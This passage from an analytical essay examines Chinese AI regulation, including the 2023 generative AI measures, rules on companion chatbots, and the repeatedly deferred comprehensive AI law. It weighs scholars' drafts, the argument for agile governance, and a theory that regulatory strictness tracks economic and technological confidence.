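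The 2026 measures may bring some testing back. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they provide for a sandbox platform to support oversight and safe innovation. Regulators could also compare China's rules with those of other countries. California, like China, requires companion chatbots to remind users to take a break, but after three hours of continuous use instead of two. It relies largely on lawsuits to enforce its rules, while China relies on the CAC. Singer and Sheehan call the two approaches parallel experiments. Comparing them could help regulators see which requirements companies can meet, but it is a poor guide to which rules protect people better, because Chinese and Californian users differ in too many other ways.

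### Protection or promotion

Angela Huyue Zhang argued in early 2024 that the generative AI measures and the local AI regulations do little to protect the public and mainly signal that the state supports the industry. Much of the text of the 2023 measures repeats duties from older laws. For example, it forbids providers to infringe intellectual property in their training data but does not define infringement. The government also badly needed investment when it changed the measures between April and July. Its crackdown on technology companies had reduced their market value by more than $1 trillion, and youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023.

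Enforcement was light too. Angela Huyue Zhang found no case in which the authorities had used the recent AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement. Lawyers reported that, from late 2023, many firms could register their security assessments with a local CAC office instead of obtaining a licence. On this reading, the regulators loosened the draft because their priorities had changed, not necessarily because they had learned anything about AI.

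Defenders can reply that the rules are demanding. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese AI companies face perhaps the highest compliance burden in the world. But that burden does not necessarily protect users much, since a lot of the work is keeping out politically unwelcome content. When the July text appeared, Zhang Linghan argued instead that failing to develop AI is the biggest threat to China's national security. On this view, it is not a fault that the measures promote the industry.

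Other rules are stronger evidence than the 2023 measures that regulators wanted to protect people as well as promote AI. The protections for delivery workers do not help the AI industry, and the ban on virtual partners for minors, which came two years after Angela Huyue Zhang wrote, takes business away from some companies. It is unclear, though, how much the protections have helped delivery workers.

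### Harms that cannot be undone

Waiting for a problem before writing a rule works when the damage can be undone. Regulators can order a company to change a news feed that has misled readers for two years, but they could not undo the deaths if an AI system helped somebody release an engineered virus. Angela Huyue Zhang argues that in crises such as Covid-19 and the property crackdown, the Chinese government can act forcefully, but by the time it does, the damage may be extremely hard to reverse. The 2023 exemption adds to the risk because a laboratory can build a dangerous model and use it internally without any assessment under the measures.

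Chinese authorities recognise catastrophic risks from AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team updated in September 2025, covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. But the framework is not binding. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models for safety before release.

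China's binding rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, with two partial exceptions. In October 2025 the legislature added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to the Cybersecurity Law. The 2026 ethics review measures apply to research and require outside experts to check highly autonomous decision systems meant for safety-sensitive settings. Neither requires developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 goes further and has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks since January 2026.

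Zhang, Kodama and colleagues suggest that regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the assessment that providers of influential public services already have to pass before launch, much as they reused the registry. They recommend making these tests compulsory. Zhang Linghan defends the present gap as deliberate, saying that the 2023 measures left room for models to develop and for a more comprehensive law as the technology matures. Xi Jinping told Party leaders in January 2026 to act early and prevent problems, and the companion rules suggest that regulators can act before a scandal occurs in China.

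These replies show only that China could act before a disaster. An assessment of whether a chatbot upholds socialist values does not measure whether it would help an amateur grow a virus. Even if regulators added a test for that, the assessment would come just before public release, when the developer might already have been using the model internally for months.

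## The comprehensive AI law: announced, deferred and taken up again, 2023 to 2026

The Chinese government announced plans for a comprehensive AI law while it was still revising its rules on chatbots. In June 2023 the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. By early December 2026 neither body had published an official draft.

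A place on the list was never a firm commitment. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, describes the history of China's privacy law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, wrote a draft for a government office in 2005, but the project stalled for years. When officials took it up again in the late 2010s, technology and the law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text survived in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Supporters of waiting can argue that an early law would soon have been out of date, but the delay left people in China without a general privacy statute while smartphones and online shopping spread.

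### Two drafts by scholars

In August 2023 a CASS team led by Zhou Hui released a model AI law as a reference for legislators. Its main instrument is a "negative list", as Jason Zhou of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI explains in the DigiChina forum. A company would need a government permit before it developed or released anything on the list. The model law leaves open how officials would draw up the list and how the permits would relate to ethics reviews. It also has stricter provisions for foundation models, which companies train on large amounts of data and can adapt to many uses. An independent body made up mainly of outsiders would report each year on the social responsibility of such a model's developer.

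In March 2024, Zhang Linghan, the law professor who describes the national rules as iterative, and scholars from other institutions published a rival to the CASS proposal. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) compares the two proposals. The CASS proposal combines the negative list with a filing system. Zhang's group sorts AI into tiers, with separate provisions for special uses and additional obligations for developers and providers of "critical AI".

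The drafts differ most in when the state intervenes. Under the CASS draft, a company would need a permit before starting a project on the list, whereas additional obligations would let it start and then regulate how it proceeds. The permit requirement could therefore cover a powerful model that a laboratory builds only for its own use, which the July 2023 measures exempt. But officials would have to judge a project before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

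### "Tolerant, cautious and gradual"

The State Council's plan for 2024 listed the draft law again, but the legislature was in no hurry to pass it. Wang Hongyu directed the office in the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission that coordinated research for a possible law. In a speech that MLex reported in November 2024, Wang said the legislature's approach would be "tolerant, cautious and gradual" and that more consensus was needed first. Wang preferred "small, flexible, and fast" legislation to a single comprehensive law like the EU's, and suggested relying on existing laws or court interpretations for questions such as whether companies may train models on copyrighted work.

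Technology companies wanted the same thing for their own reasons. They pointed to American restrictions on advanced chips and to China's gap with its US rivals, and argued that existing laws and CAC rules were enough. MLex judged that lawmakers were receptive, and noted that the ministries and agencies that regulate AI often have different agendas. Wang's remark about consensus could therefore mean either that officials were still learning or that they simply disagreed.

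The State Council's plan for 2025 no longer listed a draft AI law. It called only for advancing legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one statute or several. That December, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) reported that the internet authorities were considering a temporary rulebook while the full law remained on hold. If the report is correct, some regulators thought the existing rules left gaps that had to be filled before a statute was passed.

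### Back on the agenda

The official wording became stronger in 2026. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, was less definite. It directed the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting but set no date for considering a bill. Both passages appear in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars about the law.

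On 23 October the Party's cyberspace commission issued a plan for digital development up to 2030. According to Beijing News, the plan includes AI among the fields for "basic" legislation, along with telecommunications and the digital economy. For driverless vehicles it provides only for more research on legislation, although a draft traffic law with a chapter on them was already before the Standing Committee.

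The most explicit statement came on 3 November from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its high-technology department, said that China would systematically sum up its experience of governing AI. It would also speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with separate laws and rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

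Summing up experience before legislating fits the river phrase, but it is also a standard formula in Chinese policy documents. Wang Ruomeng did not say which experience the government would examine or who would examine it. It may matter more that the NDRC, the planning agency, made the announcement, since the CAC had led work on most of the earlier rules. A law shaped by the NDRC would probably give more weight to growth.

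Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws the committee adopted, on subjects from corruption to Antarctica, and none is an AI law. Lawmakers did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Meanwhile, the government continued to work on narrower rules. Xinhua reported that on 26 November the National Data Administration published draft guidance with twelve measures on data for AI. They cover the lawful use of data in training, payment for data, and responsibility when data changes hands. The agency promised to keep improving the rules as new problems appeared.

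### The case for waiting

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, is the best-known advocate of agile governance (敏捷治理), which means fast, adjustable regulation made in contact with the companies it covers. Xue argues that by the time regulators have thoroughly studied a technology, consulted, drafted and negotiated, the technology has changed. Xue therefore favours acting early with lighter rules that regulators expect to correct. The national expert committee that Xue chaired included agile governance among its principles for AI in 2019, so the idea predates all five sets of national rules.

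The EU's AI Act illustrates Xue's concern. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to work out rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered.

Yao Xu, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in an interview, Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), that an all-encompassing law is "by no means the best path" for China. Yao considers the EU a cautionary example because its law will be extremely hard to adjust, and prefers small, quick revisions to China's existing rules. For example, nearly 800 models had completed the filing that the 2023 measures require, and regulators could now ask whether the procedure needs reform. Yao still thinks the EU's sorting of AI by level of risk is worth trying.

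Yao also warns against copying foreign laws. Many countries modelled their privacy laws on the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation and took three or four years to pass them. By then the EU was reconsidering its own rules, and those countries had little room to change theirs.

Later events in the EU give Yao some support. An amendment in force since July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the amendment also counts against the claim that a comprehensive law is extremely hard to adjust, because the EU amended the Act about two years after it entered into force, although postponing a duty is easier than redesigning it.

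Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, expects China to pass a comprehensive AI law eventually. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi describes rules for separate fields coming first and a unified law following when conditions are ripe. Zhi argues that AI is used in such different industries that a general law written too early would consist of vague principles. Court cases, local laws and experimental legislation can supply examples in the meantime. The right moment depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the current rules work in practice.

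This is close to the river model, but it would be hard to tell when the conditions have been met. Nobody has proposed a way to measure whether legislators understand AI well enough, and the technology will keep changing. An official who wanted no law could cite these conditions to postpone one indefinitely.

### The case for a national statute

The scholars and lawyers who want faster progress begin their case with the low legal rank of the existing rules. Suppose an illustrator sues an AI company for training a model on their drawings. The 2023 measures forbid providers from infringing intellectual property, but they are only departmental rules. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, explains in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong, 2026) that a court can use them to decide how much care the company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether the training infringed copyright.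 Zeng thinks that still requires changes to copyright law or guidance from the courts.

Liability is another gap. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, reports that experts and local legislators want national law to divide responsibility among the company that provides an AI service, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it. Local legislators cannot settle this for the whole country and have little say over disputes that cross provincial borders.

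The courts have begun to fill this gap. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes, which Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026). As a rule, a company is liable for harm only if it was at fault. After an accident involving a car with driver assistance, the driver, manufacturer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. The opinion also gives developers of free, open-source models some protection from liability, because developers cannot control how others use the models.

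This is roughly the course that Wang Hongyu recommended in 2024, and it weakens the claim that only a comprehensive law can deal with liability. But courts act only after someone has sued, and they cannot set up a licensing system or decide which ministry should inspect a laboratory.

A third complaint concerns overlapping regulators. Zhong describes ministries that each look after their own field, which leaves gaps where risks cross fields. Companies, meanwhile, face similar demands from several regulators. In October 2026 four institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, released another scholars' draft of an AI law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), the draft is meant to protect users' rights and reduce duplicated compliance work, excessive approvals before launch and the burden on small firms. Such a law would reduce regulation for some companies, which may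 win over part of the industry that resisted a comprehensive law in 2024.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Zhong argues for legislation but reports an early consensus among scholars that China should not try to pass one comprehensive law in a single step. Several of the experts Zhong interviewed mention the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control early on, when its risks are hard to foresee, but hard to control by the time the risks are clear.

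Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University who took part in the Legal Daily interview with Zhi, suggests easing the conflict by having the law concentrate on a framework. The framework would name the values that everyone in the industry has to respect and set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. A statute could then, for example, require testing for dangerous models and make a particular agency responsible, while the agency revises the list of tests every year. Xue's objection to slow rulemaking applies mostly to the list, and much less to the decision about who should maintain it.

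### Confidence and the economy

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, offer a rival explanation in which learning plays a smaller part. They argue that the government tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind and needs growth. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How China saw its AI | Economy | Regulation |
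|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, or ahead, in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Looser |
| From early 2025 | At the frontier, after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled in mid-2025 |

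On this account, talk of a national AI law grew while leaders were confident. After ChatGPT's release, they needed Chinese companies to catch up, so they postponed the law and made smaller changes to existing rules.

The cycle explains the direction of policy better than learning does, because experience can persuade a regulator to make a rule either stricter or looser, and a theory of learning does not predict which. Singer and Sheehan can explain why the CAC softened its draft on generative AI in 2023 by pointing to the troubled economy and the NDRC's growing influence.

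The official plans fit the cycle less well. The State Council announced the AI law in June 2023, when youth unemployment was at its peak and Chinese models were behind. It dropped the draft from its plan in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence. Both moves were the opposite of what the theory predicts. Legislative plans may lag behind events, and the weak economy could explain the caution of 2025. But if either the economy or confidence in Chinese AI can explain a decision whenever the two conflict, the theory is difficult to prove wrong.

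Singer and Sheehan admit that the period since early 2025 is hard to predict, because confidence is high while the economy is weak. They call this the first time since 2017 that the two factors have diverged, but their own account suggests that they also diverged from 2017 to 2020, when the economy was growing steadily and China saw itself as catching up. Regulation was light in those years, which may mean that technological confidence has the stronger influence. If so, one would expect renewed work on a comprehensive law in 2026. But a single earlier case is weak evidence, especially as AI was then so new that regulators had few rules to apply.

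Learning explains the content of the rules better than the cycle does. The cycle does not explain why the CAC kept the same algorithm registry through strict and loose periods, or why the 2026 rules on companion chatbots became stricter for children while exempting work assistants. Singer and Sheehan themselves write that the first two sets of rules gave CAC staff practical experience of which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

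Regulators may also have relaxed partly because of what they had learned about the technology. The CAC accepted filings from 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan see this as a sign that the authorities had become more confident of controlling what chatbots say. They also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous, because a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a viral post can reach millions. If so, the learning that led them to relax concerned censorship more than safety.

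The two explanations are therefore mostly compatible. Political conditions seem to have influenced how strict regulators wanted to be, and experience influenced which tools they used. An economic slump in 2027 would help show which explanation better accounts for the timing. If the government then shelved the comprehensive law again, after saying that it had the experience to write one, learning would look like the weaker explanation.

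### What a late law would have to take from earlier rules

Under the reform-era method, a statute can come late. China's permanent bankruptcy law came twenty years after the trial version, so an AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would be early by comparison. The delay alone would not rule it out as an outcome of experimentation, but legislators would have to show that earlier rules and trials had changed what they wrote.

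Zhi wants to raise algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessments to a higher legal rank, which would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. But putting a procedure into a statute also makes it harder to change. Before that happens, the CAC could use its several years of filings to find out which questions revealed a real danger and which only produced paperwork. Some companies had to file repeatedly for a single app, so some filing requirements could probably be merged or dropped. The drafters would also ignore one of the clearest lessons available if they again required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, one of the duties that the CAC corrected in 2023.

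Local legislation could supply more evidence, but much of it is very recent. Liaowang reports that Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had AI regulations at the first-reading stage in 2026, and that Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. Guangdong and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. Many of these texts gather the national duties on filing, labelling and ethics review into one document, so they resemble small comprehensive laws. They also differ in ways worth comparing. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care and finance when the people affected ask. Hangzhou's would provide for action against employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.

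Zhang Linghan told the magazine that such laws scout the way for national legislation, and that their final form and effects were worth watching. Those effects will take time to appear. Shenzhen's AI regulation has been in force since November 2022, long enough for the city's congress to inspect how it was working. The inspectors found that agencies were more willing to publish lists of possible uses for AI than to use it, and the city took up their proposals in later policies. This was a useful finding about promoting AI, but it took years to obtain. If the comprehensive law the NDRC wants passes quickly, legislators will be able to copy Jiangsu's duty to explain decisions, but they will not yet know whether patients and borrowers in Jiangsu got explanations they could use.
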